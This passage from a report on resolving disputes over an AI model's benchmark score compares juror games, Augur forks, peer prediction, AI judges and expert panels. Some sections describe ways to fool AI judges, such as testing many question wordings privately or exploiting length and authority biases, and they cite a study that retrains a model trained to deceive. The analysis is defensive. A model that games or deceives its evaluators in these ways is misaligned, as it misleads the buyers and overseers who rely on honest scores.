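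Kleros's deposits are supposed to make such shortcuts unprofitable, but they work only if careful jurors match more final rulings than lazy ones. Suppose a court for AI evaluations upholds the laboratory in 70% of cases, so a juror who always votes for the laboratory matches 70% of rulings. If the evidence is so thin that careful jurors match only 65%, reading the case lowers a juror's income even if it takes no time. A larger deposit makes this worse, because careful jurors lose it more often.

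Paying jurors a fixed fee wouldn't help either. They would have no financial reason to study the evidence and would do best to flip a coin, as *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* points out.

### Strangers who can talk to each other

Austin Williams and Jack Peterson helped write Augur's white paper, but they doubt that oracles based on Schelling points will work. In *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, they object that Schelling's idea applies to people who can't communicate fully or can't make binding agreements. But blockchain users can discuss a case online and enforce a deal with a smart contract. A group large enough to control the verdict can agree to lie, and its members then collect the reward for voting with the majority.

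Their alternative is for the oracle's future customers to punish liars by paying fees only to holders whose tokens backed the truth last time. Augur's forks work on the same principle. But Williams and Peterson acknowledge that within a single round, a customer gains nothing by punishing liars instead of truth-tellers, so honest behaviour is only one of several stable outcomes. They expect customers to choose it because they will need the oracle again.

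Customers also have to know who lied, so Williams and Peterson define the true answer narrowly. It must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In practice, they say, any user with web access should be able to verify it quickly. If no answer passes this test, the correct ruling is Invalid, even if one is right.

This definition could reward a laboratory for secrecy. Suppose the contract excludes leaked questions, M saw them, and only the laboratory can prove it. The correct ruling is Invalid, so each of the laboratory's Yes shares pays half a DAI instead of nothing. Holders might also disagree about whether a leak has become common knowledge, so even an Invalid ruling may not settle the dispute.

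### Learning to vote for the wrong answer

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, modelled jurors who care only about their payment and the effort of reading a case. With no effort, every juror is right half the time. With one unit of effort, a well-informed juror is right 82% of the time, but a misinformed juror, whose background knowledge is misleading, is right only 18% of the time. In the dispute over M, a misinformed juror could be someone who reads the laboratory's technical report closely and believes a false statement in it.

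The jurors don't know whether they are well-informed or misinformed. They compare their own conclusions with past rulings, and if the two usually disagree, they start voting against their own conclusions. This can correct a misinformed juror, but it can also lead a well-informed one to vote for falsehoods.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach proved two discouraging results that hold for any payment based on how many jurors voted the same way. First, having no juror make any effort is always stable, because reading the case doesn't help a juror match people who vote at random. Second, every stable voting pattern that probably produces the right verdict has a mirror image that produces the wrong one with the same probability, and jurors make the same effort and earn the same amount in both.

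Their simulations gave 100 jurors an initial level of effort and let them adjust it over 50 rounds. When the payment for being in the majority was below about 2.5 units of effort, verdicts were mostly random. Above that level, the jury usually found the truth if well-informed jurors clearly outnumbered misinformed ones, and usually missed it if the reverse was true. When the two groups were about equal in size, the outcome was close to a coin toss. Verdicts also stayed mostly random when jurors started with little effort. Under one payment rule designed to make 75% of votes correct, effort faded over the rounds even though the jury had begun well.

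Caragiannis and Schwartzbach conclude that suitable payments can lead jurors to the truth if they are well informed on average. Jurors may be well informed about a wrong answer key, where a textbook can correct a juror's mistake. They are less likely to be well informed about a claim involving hidden training data, because the laboratory wrote most of what they can read. If a new court's first rulings accepted laboratories' statements, later jurors with better information would lose money by using it.

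### When is 65% support enough?

Suppose a well-informed challenger expects 65% of reviewers to agree that leaked questions invalidate M's score. This isn't the same as a 65% chance of winning, because the verdict depends on the majority. If each of N jurors independently agrees with probability s, the chance that most of them do is

P = Σ C(N, k) sᵏ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from N. *Accord* uses this formula, which goes back to Condorcet, to show how larger juries can be more accurate.

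The table applies it to a system where a jury decides the winner but the stakes follow Augur's two-to-one rule. The challenger gains (1 − β)/2 of the stake by winning and loses all of it otherwise.

| Jurors | Chance that most agree with the challenger | Expected profit on 100 REP, no burn | With a 20% burn | With a 50% burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | −2.5 | −9.0 | −18.8 |
| 3 | 71.8% | +7.7 | +0.6 | −10.2 |
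| 7 | 80.0% | +20.0 | +12.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 88.7% | +33.0 | +24.1 | +10.8 |
| 31 | 95.8% | +43.6 | +34.1 | +19.7 |

With three jurors and Augur's burn, the challenger can expect to make 0.6 REP, which wouldn't pay for any investigation. The challenge looks much better with a jury of 31, but only if the jurors form their opinions separately. *Accord* warns that shared sources, common misinformation and professional bias make jurors err together, so a large jury may be no better than a small one.

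The challenger may also be unsure how persuasive the evidence will be. Suppose it is equally likely that 85% of jurors will accept it or that only 45% will. The average is still 65%, but the chance of winning with 31 jurors falls from 96% to 64%, slightly below the 68% chance with three jurors. With 31 jurors and Augur's burn, the challenger would lose about 10 REP on average for every 100 staked. Adding jurors can't remove this uncertainty, because they would all judge the same evidence.

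An Augur fork has no jury, so 65% of the migrated REP would guarantee a win. The challenger needs to know the probability that support, weighted by REP, will exceed one half. A poll showing that 65% of AI researchers agree wouldn't provide that probability.

Williams and Peterson say the burn is meant to stop people with enough capital from forcing forks for free. But raising it to 50% would turn the challenger's expected profit before three jurors into an expected loss of 10.2 REP. A crank who wrongly believed he had a 72% chance of winning would calculate the same loss and also stay out. The burn discourages people according to how confident they are, whether or not their confidence is justified.

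Burning part of the stake may also fail to discourage a frivolous challenger who expects nobody to respond. With a 90% chance of winning by default, that challenger could expect a profit of 12.5 REP per 100 staked, even with a 50% burn.

### A fork that both sides survive

If neither side gives up, an Augur dispute ends in a fork. The white paper *Augur* limits markets to events with objectively knowable outcomes, but if a dispute over an ambiguous event led to a fork, Augur's token, REP, could keep some value in two of the resulting universes. Augur's incentives would then work very differently.

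If REP and traders both split evenly between two universes, each universe has half the tokens and earns half the fees, so REP keeps roughly its old price in both. Augur adds 40% to the dispute stakes on every side of a fork. After dilution from the new tokens, people who staked on either answer would be more than 35% better off, while holders who hadn't staked would lose between 1% and 3%. Both sides would have a good reason to keep disputing until the market forked, even though the threat of a fork is supposed to make one of them stop.

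Developers working on a successor to Augur have calculated the effect of an even split under different rules. Their example has 200 REP worth $1 each and $50 of traders' money. REP holders send 100 REP to universe A and 100 to universe B, and half the money follows each group. Traders' bets are copied into both universes, so each universe owes $50 but has only $25. Each then creates 35 new REP and auctions them to raise the other $25.

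The example assumes that REP in each universe is worth $100 in total. With 135 tokens, each is worth about 74 cents.

| Group | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders who chose A | $100 | $74.07 | −$25.93 |
| Holders who chose B | $100 | $74.07 | −$25.93 |
| Traders | $50 | $100 | +$50 |
| Auction buyers | $50 | $51.85 | +$1.85 |

Traders who bet on A win in universe A, and those who bet on B win in universe B. When REP holders split evenly, they pay for this by losing about 26% whichever side they chose, so a holder who spent days studying the evidence on M does no better than one who guessed. In the developers' example of a clear falsehood, by contrast, the 5% who back it lose three quarters of their money and everyone else gains about 3%.

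The loss gives holders a reason to keep ambiguous questions out of the system. It could be larger than 26%, because the example assumes that no users leave altogether after the split.

### Leaving only if enough others do

A fork forces every Augur holder to take a side, even if they think reasonable people could disagree. George proposed a gentler procedure for Kleros in *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*. When token holders vote, they also state the smallest share of all tokens, from 0 to 50%, that would have to join a minority fork for them to join it too. Someone may consider a ruling unjust but still prefer staying in the main community to leaving with 3% of it.

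Suppose five people hold all the tokens and vote on M. Yes wins with 55%, so only the No voters might leave.

| Holder | Share of tokens | Vote | Minimum support needed to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | Yes | Not used | Stays |
| Ben | 25% | Yes | Not used | Stays |
| Cleo | 20% | No | 15% | Leaves |
| Dan | 15% | No | 40% | Stays |
| Eve | 10% | No | 50% | Stays |

The procedure starts with all three No voters, who hold 45% of the tokens. It looks at the most demanding one, Eve, who wants 50%. That is more than 45%, so Eve stays and the group shrinks to 35%. Dan wants 40%, so Dan stays too. Cleo is left with 20% of the tokens, which is above Cleo's minimum of 15%, and leaves alone. (George's list of steps has the comparison the wrong way round, but the explanation after it makes the rule clear.)

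The procedure finds the largest minority fork that everyone in it would accept, but small changes can have large effects. If Eve had asked for 40% instead of 50%, all three would have left together, taking 45% of the tokens instead of 20%.

The main fork still settles payments in existing contracts, so Cleo's departure wouldn't change who got paid for M's score. It would protect Cleo from sharing a token with people whose ruling Cleo considered dishonest.

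One commenter objected that voters would follow the majority, as in Keynes's beauty contest, where people win by guessing which faces others will choose. George replied that stock prices have the same weakness and are still useful. He also argued that users would avoid a court known for unjust rulings, so its token would lose value. The commenter wasn't persuaded that thresholds would help, because holders need to end up where future users go, which they may not be able to predict from other holders' votes. This is a serious problem for an AI court, whose future customers might include the laboratories it judges.

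### Faults that reasonable people can agree on

EigenLayer lets people use tokens they have already staked on Ethereum to guarantee other services. In 2024 its developer, Eigen Labs, proposed a separate token called EIGEN for promises that a smart contract can't check. EIGEN covers "intersubjective" faults, on which "any two reasonable, observant humans will agree". A clear example is an oracle reporting the price of a bitcoin as $1.

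A summary by Eigen Labs distinguishes these faults from three other kinds. A program can prove an objective fault mathematically. Only the victim can observe a non-attributable fault, such as a group secretly leaking someone's data. Observers may never agree on a subjective matter, such as which New York restaurant is best. EIGEN excludes the last two kinds.

Eigen Labs lists running a specific piece of AI code as a task that EIGEN could cover, so a dispute over the arithmetic behind an open model's score would fit. The claim that M saw the test questions would fit only if outsiders could examine the evidence. Whether an AI-written paper is good research would usually be too subjective. Some faults are also visible only to people watching when they happen, and a test of a closed model may be impossible to repeat once its owner withdraws that version.

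When stakers commit an intersubjective fault, a challenger creates a new version of the token in which those stakers hold nothing, and everyone else decides which version to value. The challenger must first burn some of the original tokens and is compensated only in the new version, so they lose those tokens if people ignore it. In Augur, the burn comes out of the losing stake after a verdict, whereas here the challenger pays it to have the whole community look at a case. The burn must be large enough to prevent pointless challenges without excluding honest ones.

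Eigen Labs uses the term "intersubjective collapse" for what happens when honest observers disagree, and recommends settling as many details as possible in advance. A price oracle's rules could exempt errors below 1% from punishment and leave those between 1% and 5% to people's judgement. A contract on M could keep the first report unless the corrected score fell below 78%. This would prevent disputes over a fraction of a point, but the parties would still have to decide whether "corrected" means removing leaked questions.

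EIGEN is supposed to take a stake only if the fault is "beyond a reasonable doubt". This protects honest evaluators from losing money over a difficult question. It also leaves the first answer in place when a case is unclear, so a laboratory that reports its own score gets the benefit of the doubt. The size of the burn was unclear at launch, when Eigen Labs had only partly implemented the protocol and hadn't set all its parameters.

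### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

A simple Schelling scheme pays two people for giving the same answer. *Peer prediction* is a broader family of methods that score people's reports by comparing them with other reports, and many newer versions are designed to avoid rewarding easy agreement.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a payment rule for reviewers who judge many items. It pays them for matching each other, minus the matches expected by chance from their reports on other items. Suppose two reviewers check test B for leaked questions. Each flags 30% of the questions, and they agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, so their average score is 0.90 − 0.58 = 0.32. If they both call every question clean without checking, they always agree, but their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

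They can still exploit the system by agreeing on something easy to see. If both flag every question that is longer than average, about half of them, they always agree and score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This pays better than honest work and takes almost no effort.

Gao and colleagues proved that such shortcuts are a general problem. When reviewers can see an easily found clue as well as the information that matters, no method can guarantee that honest work pays best using only their reports, without prior knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. The reports alone don't show which pattern in them is the useful one. In some experiments with people, participants reported truthfully, but in one, they colluded on uninformative answers.

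Gao and colleagues' preferred remedy is to compare a few reports with a trusted evaluator's. Suppose careful work costs a reviewer $5 and raises the chance of matching the evaluator from 50% to 90%. With a $50 bonus for matching, careful work pays if the evaluator checks at least a quarter of the reports, whatever other reviewers do. They found that combining these checks with any suitable peer prediction method they knew of required more checks than using the checks alone, because the peer payments also reward collusion.

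*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes a different repair by Kong and Schoenebeck, which pays careful reviewers for predicting what careless ones will report. If careless reviewers judge a question by its length, for example, a reviewer who has read it properly can also see its length and report that along with their own judgment. This requires careful reviewers to have all the information that careless ones use, which they may not have if the careless ones have privately agreed on what to report.

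Peer prediction has recently had some success in judging AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored a model's answer by how much it helped another model, the expert, to predict a third model's answer. If seeing the answer raises the expert's probability for the third model's answer from 25% to 50%, the score is log(0.50/0.25), or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 12.5%, the score is about −0.69. The expert doesn't have to be able to identify the correct answer.

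Peer prediction worked even with very weak experts. Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model trained to deceive and retrained it using scores from a model about one sixtieth its size. The larger model recovered most of its lost truthfulness. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

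Qiu and colleagues also proved that honesty is a stable strategy, meaning that no participant can do better by changing strategy alone, and that it earns at least as much as any other stable strategy. This doesn't prevent several participants from agreeing to change together, or a laboratory from paying them to do so. Models trained on similar data might even make the same mistake without any agreement. The proof also assumes that each model has one private answer to report, and Gao and colleagues showed that this kind of guarantee fails when participants can also see a clue that takes little effort to get.

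A court could use peer prediction to check whether individual questions in test B had leaked, because there are many questions and each reviewer can gather separate evidence. But whether the contract should count those questions is a single issue, and every reviewer reads the same words to decide it, so scoring their agreement would show only which interpretation is more popular.

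## Would a neutral first verdict, experts or AI judges do better?

In an Augur market on model M, the laboratory can name itself as the designated reporter and report its own score. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes giving that job to an AI judge with no money in the market, and fixing the judge's weights and prompt before trading starts. Token holders could overturn the judge's answer only with a supermajority.

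Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, had suggested something similar in January 2026, according to ForkLog's *AI Can Democratise Prediction Markets*. Hall's version, which the investment firm a16z crypto published, also locks in the model and prompt from the start. Gensyn adds a calculation of how large the supermajority should be.

### Choosing the supermajority

Let ε be the probability that the AI model's answer is wrong, and α the share of votes needed to overturn that answer. An attacker wants a false verdict, and Gensyn assumes that everyone else knows the truth and votes for it.

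If the model is right, the attacker needs a share α of the votes to overturn its answer. If the model is wrong, the other voters need α to correct it, so the attacker needs only slightly more than 1 − α to block them.

Gensyn scores the ease of each attack as one minus the share of votes it takes, multiplied by the probability that the attacker gets the chance to try it. The system's vulnerability is the larger of the two scores:

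max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

Raising α lowers the first score and raises the second, so the vulnerability is smallest where the two are equal. They are equal at α = 1 − ε, where the vulnerability is ε(1 − ε).

| Model's error rate (ε) | Votes needed to overturn (α) | Vulnerability | Votes that can protect a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.475 | Just over 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | Just over 5% |
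| 30% | 50% | 0.35 | Just over 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.21 | Just over 30% |
| 30% | 95% | 0.285 | Just over 5% |

The result depends on the first answer being neutral, meaning that nobody's bets can influence it. In UMA's system, anyone can propose an answer after looking at the bets, so an attacker can ensure that the first answer is false. Gensyn proves that the vulnerability is then at least 0.5, whatever the threshold. Neutrality alone isn't enough, though, because as Gensyn points out, a judge with no ability to assess the question could also be perfectly neutral.

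The vulnerability differs from the probability of a false verdict. With a simple majority, the formula gives a lower vulnerability for a model that is wrong 30% of the time than for one that is wrong 5% of the time, because the worse model leaves an attacker fewer correct answers to overturn.

Requiring a 95% supermajority to overturn the model's answer is a good defence against a few very large holders, like those who dominate UMA's votes, but a poor one against everybody else. Someone with 60% of the votes would control every verdict under a simple majority. The 95% rule limits that person to getting a false verdict when the model has already made a mistake. But it also lets someone with only 10% of the votes, who is powerless under a simple majority, block the correction of every mistake the model makes.

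Suppose REP holders did the voting on M, all of them took part, and the AI model had wrongly answered Yes. At June 2026 prices, the laboratory could protect that answer with about $486,000 worth of REP, compared with $4.86 million under a simple majority. The laboratory would still own the tokens afterwards.

### Three assumptions that fail for model M

Gensyn's honest voters all know the truth, but honest voters don't know it if M's training data is secret. Suppose M did see the test questions and 65% of honest voters are persuaded of it. A wrong Yes from the AI model would survive even without an attacker, because 65% is below both the 70% and the 95% threshold. On hard questions, the AI model would in effect be the final judge, so the system's error rate would be the same as the model's.

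The judge may also be connected to one of the parties. Gensyn's definition of neutrality covers bets and stakes inside the market, but it doesn't cover a judge built by the laboratory that made M or by a competitor. Few companies can build a leading model, and most of them would have an interest in how M's score compares with their own models' scores.

Finally, people can learn to predict the judge's mistakes. If the weights and prompt are public, the laboratory can run the judge privately before the market opens. It could try fifty wordings of the question and submit one that produces a false Yes. An average error rate of 5% would be a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on a question chosen this way. Keeping the weights secret prevents such testing, but then outsiders can't check that the owner hasn't changed the model.

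Gensyn recognises that predictable errors make an attack cheaper. If a question has several possible answers and the model's mistakes are spread evenly among them, the model will seldom give the particular false answer an attacker wants. For a contract on which of five models leads a leaderboard, with a judge that is wrong 30% of the time, evenly spread errors raise the best threshold from 70% to 90% and cut the vulnerability from 0.21 to 0.07. This benefit disappears if the judge always errs in favour of the same laboratory. It never applies to a yes-or-no contract like the one on M, because there is only one wrong answer.

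Gensyn suggests auditing a judge on questions with known answers and paying people to find its biases. It concedes that its analysis assumes there is a fact to discover, and the dispute over Zelensky's suit may not have had one. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the idea, since it is developing an oracle of this kind and names benchmark grading as another use for the research.

### How often are AI judges right?

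Chainlink, a large supplier of oracles, tested GPT-4o on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025, *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*). The model searched the web, extracted the facts and gave an answer, which matched the official result 89.3% of the time. Accuracy was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics.

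GPT-4o had trouble with questions about time, such as how often Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin in a month or which of two announcements came first. Rewriting questions with explicit dates improved its answers.

UMA's own Truth Bot was right 75% of the time, compared with 98.2% for answers proposed by people, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Many of the bot's errors came from answering before the deadline. On sports and asset prices, its accuracy was 99.3%.

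Tarun Kota of Yale, who wrote *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models would do better together by giving models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta the same search results for 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence raised this to 83.4%. If three models with 82% accuracy made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

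Letting the models read one another's arguments lowered accuracy to 76%. Kota found that a confident model with the wrong answer could persuade the others to abandon the right one.

Results also varied by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of the 50 questions about companies and 60% of the ten about science and technology. A question about M's score would probably belong to one of the last two groups, but those samples are too small to estimate accuracy reliably.

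The models' mistakes were partly predictable. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. That implies an accuracy of about 70% on the rest, so the two error rates in the worked example are realistic for easy and hard questions. Gensyn would let the threshold vary with the model's confidence, if that confidence is accurate. Kota would instead send the hard questions to people, which seems wiser when voters might not be able to correct the model.

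These tests used models well behind the best available in late 2026. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes about dates and sources, but they still couldn't read M's training data unless the laboratory shared it.

An AI judge may also give a different verdict when someone runs it again. Wen and colleagues rated Qwen Max as very stable over three runs in 96% of disputed Polymarket markets, but GPT-4o in only 64%. A contract that uses an AI judge should therefore specify how many runs count, or a losing party will ask for another run.

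### Which evidence would an AI judge prefer?

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews studies of AI models that grade other models' answers. These judges tend to favour their own model family and longer answers. They can prefer an eloquent answer to a more accurate one, and some researchers have deliberately attacked them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how far irrelevant features could sway a judge's choice across 12 kinds of bias. Most of the judges were badly affected, and even a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several biases.

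In the dispute over M, the laboratory could submit a long, polished technical report signed by well-known researchers, while the challenger might submit a short analysis under an unfamiliar name. If the judge responds to length, style or authority, the laboratory has an advantage before the judge considers any evidence about leaked questions. Removing names and putting both submissions into the same format would help, but not with a judge that trusts the laboratory's statements because they make up most of what anyone has published about M.

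### Trueo's council, token holders and attesters

Trueo, a betting market formerly called Truemarkets, uses people at every stage. In the procedure described in Truemarkets' *Enshrined Oracle*, someone proposes an answer with a $750 bond, and a challenger has 12 hours to match the bond. An Oracle Council then rules. Anyone who disagrees can pay a larger bond to send the case to holders of the TRUE token (Truemarkets gives the amount as both $5,000 and $7,500). After that vote, someone with at least 250,000 TRUE can ask for a final ruling from 11 "attesters" drawn at random.

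The council is supposed to provide the expertise. According to Truemarkets' *Bonds and Slashing*, token holders should mostly defer to it and step in if its members collude or make a gross error. Attesters should likewise defer to token holders unless those holders are manipulating the result.

People who bring an honest dispute are supposed to keep their bond even if they lose. Someone with a 40% chance of showing that M's score is wrong could therefore challenge it without expecting to lose money on the bond. In Augur, that person would need a 71% chance to break even. However, the council has to judge who acted in good faith, which Augur's automatic rule doesn't require.

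One Trueo dispute concerned whether a ship had paid in cryptocurrency for safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026. The market's rules defined "cryptocurrency", set a deadline and required confirmation by two independent sources from a list. The challenger argued for Yes, citing news reports and the same answer from Google's Gemini. The council rejected this argument, and token holders kept the answer at No with 85.3% of the vote (Trueo, *Will a shipping vessel pay crypto for safe passage*, 2026). All four options on the ballot left the bonds untouched.

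Another dispute was over whether Polymarket would launch a token in 2026. In April, Polymarket introduced pUSD, a dollar-backed token that customers use for betting, and the council voted 3–2 that this counted. One member of the majority admitted that the wording was ambiguous and missed what the market was really about, but thought pUSD met the literal terms. Token holders and attesters overruled the council and reset the market, according to MEXC's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Recommends Decentralized Oracles For Trueo’s Prediction Market* (2026).

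A reset was sensible because Polymarket still had eight months to launch the kind of token most traders had in mind. But the council was split, and then the people meant to defer to it didn't. Experts can disagree about a badly worded contract as easily as token holders can, so a council could well split in the same way if the contract on M doesn't specify whether leaked questions count.

The judges' independence is also limited. Truemarkets' *Oracle Council* explains that the protocol selects and pays council members. Attesters are supposed to check the token holders, but Truemarkets' *Attesters* shows that the protocol's governance chooses the attesters too. A group that controlled the token could therefore influence who was chosen to check it. The initial pool of about 100 attesters came from the Ethereum community, so few are likely to know much about AI evaluation. Buterin recommended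 that attesters vote in private to reduce pressure from large token holders.

Trueo's procedure may soon change. In September 2026, Trueo announced a move to Ethereum's main network and said it would build a new version of its oracle, according to The Block's *Onchain prediction market Trueo migrates to Ethereum* (2026).

### A proved verdict with a jury behind it

*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) combines a machine's verdict with a human appeal. Its example is a landowner who earns carbon credits for keeping trees alive. A small neural network compares new and old satellite images of the land and produces a score. The company running the network supplies a cryptographic proof that the agreed network produced the score, and a smart contract checks the proof. A landowner who disagrees with the score can appeal to a jury.

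The proof guarantees only that the calculation was done correctly, so the system could prove a wrong answer as easily as a right one. In one test, the second image showed fewer plants than the first. The larger of two networks detected this, but the smaller one wrongly gave the pair a similarity score of 0.60, above the cutoff of 0.5.

Jurors can ask for a heat map showing which parts of the image most affected the score. Esposito and colleagues worried that the company might fake this explanation, so they also worked out how to prove it was genuine. A juror could generate the heat map in about four seconds of computing time, or check a proof of it in half a second. But producing the proof takes so much computing that it would save time overall only with about 2,250 jurors or more.

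A juror's voting weight would depend on stake and reputation. Reputation rises by a point when a juror matches the final verdict and falls by a point otherwise, so it rewards agreement, as Kleros's payments do. The weight also grows with the square root of the stake, to limit the power of rich jurors, but a juror can get around this by splitting the stake across several accounts. A newcomer with 100 tokens and a reputation of 1 has a weight of 10, while four such accounts with 25 tokens each have a combined weight of 20. A high minimum stake would limit this splitting.

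Esposito and colleagues built the proofs but only proposed the voting, so there is no evidence of how jurors would behave. The network they used for the explanations had 463 parameters. The Llama model in Verde's tests has about 17 million times as many, and that size is one reason Verde recomputes a single disputed step instead of proving the whole computation. A heat map can show which parts of a photograph influenced a network's output, but there is no comparable picture of why a judge believed the laboratory about its training data.

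### Three named experts

A simpler option is to appoint a panel and do without tokens. Kalshi has an Outcome Review Committee for ambiguous cases, but the company runs it. The laboratory and its customer could instead agree on three outside experts before anyone tests M. The experts would disclose their financial interests, hear both sides and publish their reasons. If a smart contract holds the payment, any two of the experts could sign to release it.

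Three experts working for three days at the earlier rate of $1,000 a day each would cost $9,000. The laboratory and the customer could each pay half in advance. A challenger would pay a fee of, say, $2,000 and get it back unless the panel found the complaint frivolous. This copies Trueo's best rule without a token.

The refundable fee removes most of the risk from an honest challenge, but it doesn't pay for the investigation. A challenger who spends $5,000 on evidence and has a 75% chance of winning would need a reward of about $6,700 for a successful challenge to cover that cost on average. In an Augur dispute with a 20% burn, the same person would have to stake $100,000 to recover the $5,000 on average.

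Named experts can also see evidence that an anonymous jury can't, because they can sign a confidentiality agreement and search M's training data for the test questions. METR's agreement with Anthropic similarly allows it to examine private records. In this dispute, such access matters more than any voting rule because it could replace a guess about leaked questions with evidence.

One objection is that three people are easier to corrupt than thousands. The laboratory would know whom to approach, and an expert earning $3,000 might be tempted by a small share of the $25 million profit on its order. Many people qualified to judge M have worked for a leading laboratory or hope to. Drawing the three at random from a longer list would make it harder to bribe them in advance, and each side could reject people with conflicts of interest.

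However, experts have careers to lose, and taking a bribe would expose them to legal action. Other specialists can also spot bad arguments in the experts' published reasons, whereas a UMA holder can vote without giving any reason. Outsiders may still not trust a panel that the laboratory helped to choose, which is a serious weakness for a public betting market with thousands of strangers but hardly matters in a dispute between two companies that both agreed to the panel.

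The panel must also be allowed to say that it can't tell. Otherwise the experts would have to guess, like the jurors in Kleros. The contract should set out what happens if the panel can't tell, perhaps a refund or a new test on unseen questions.

### Writing a claim that people can judge

Any judge will do better if the parties settle the details before they know the score. For M, the contract could specify the exact versions of the model and test, the prompts and the settings, and use the average of five runs instead of the best one. It could also exclude faulty and leaked questions from the total, counting a question as leaked if 12 consecutive words of it appear in the training data. This rule would miss translations and paraphrases, but people could apply it consistently.

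The contract should also deal with secrecy. It could require the panel to presume that questions leaked if the laboratory refuses to let the panel search the data. That would stop the laboratory from gaining by withholding evidence, but the laboratory would have to agree to the rule in advance.

It also helps to split a dispute into separate rulings, so that nobody has to be an expert in everything. A referee can rerun the disputed calculation, subject specialists can check the answer key, and the panel can decide what the contract means.

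However, separate rulings can change who wins. For example, the laboratory might get paid only if it succeeds on all three issues, and each expert might find a different fault.

| | Was the score computed correctly? | Is the answer key sound? | Does the contract count the disputed questions? | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Challenger should win |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Challenger should win |
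| Expert 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Challenger should win |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Challenger should win |

If the panel votes issue by issue, the laboratory wins every vote 2–1, but if the panel votes once on the outcome, the challenger wins 3–0. The contract has to specify the method beforehand. Voting by issue is usually better here, because a rerun could show whether Expert 1 is right about the computation, whereas a single vote would hide an error in that judgment.

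The last precaution is to limit how much money depends on the verdict. The customer's whole $50 million order depends on M reaching 80%, so one question could be worth $25 million in profit to the laboratory. The customer could instead buy M whatever its score and pay $500,000 less for each point below 82%. Turning a true 74% into a false 82% would then earn the laboratory $4 million.

That is still too much for Augur to protect reliably. It is less than the $4.86 million cost of winning a fork under the developers' assumptions, but about twice the cost if only 20% of REP reaches the true universe. A cap of $1 million would leave more room for error. The customer has to write this cap into the contract, because an oracle has no access to the contract and can't impose one. The customer could also hold back part of the price until M passes a test on the customer's private questions, since a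 bought verdict wouldn't help M pass it.
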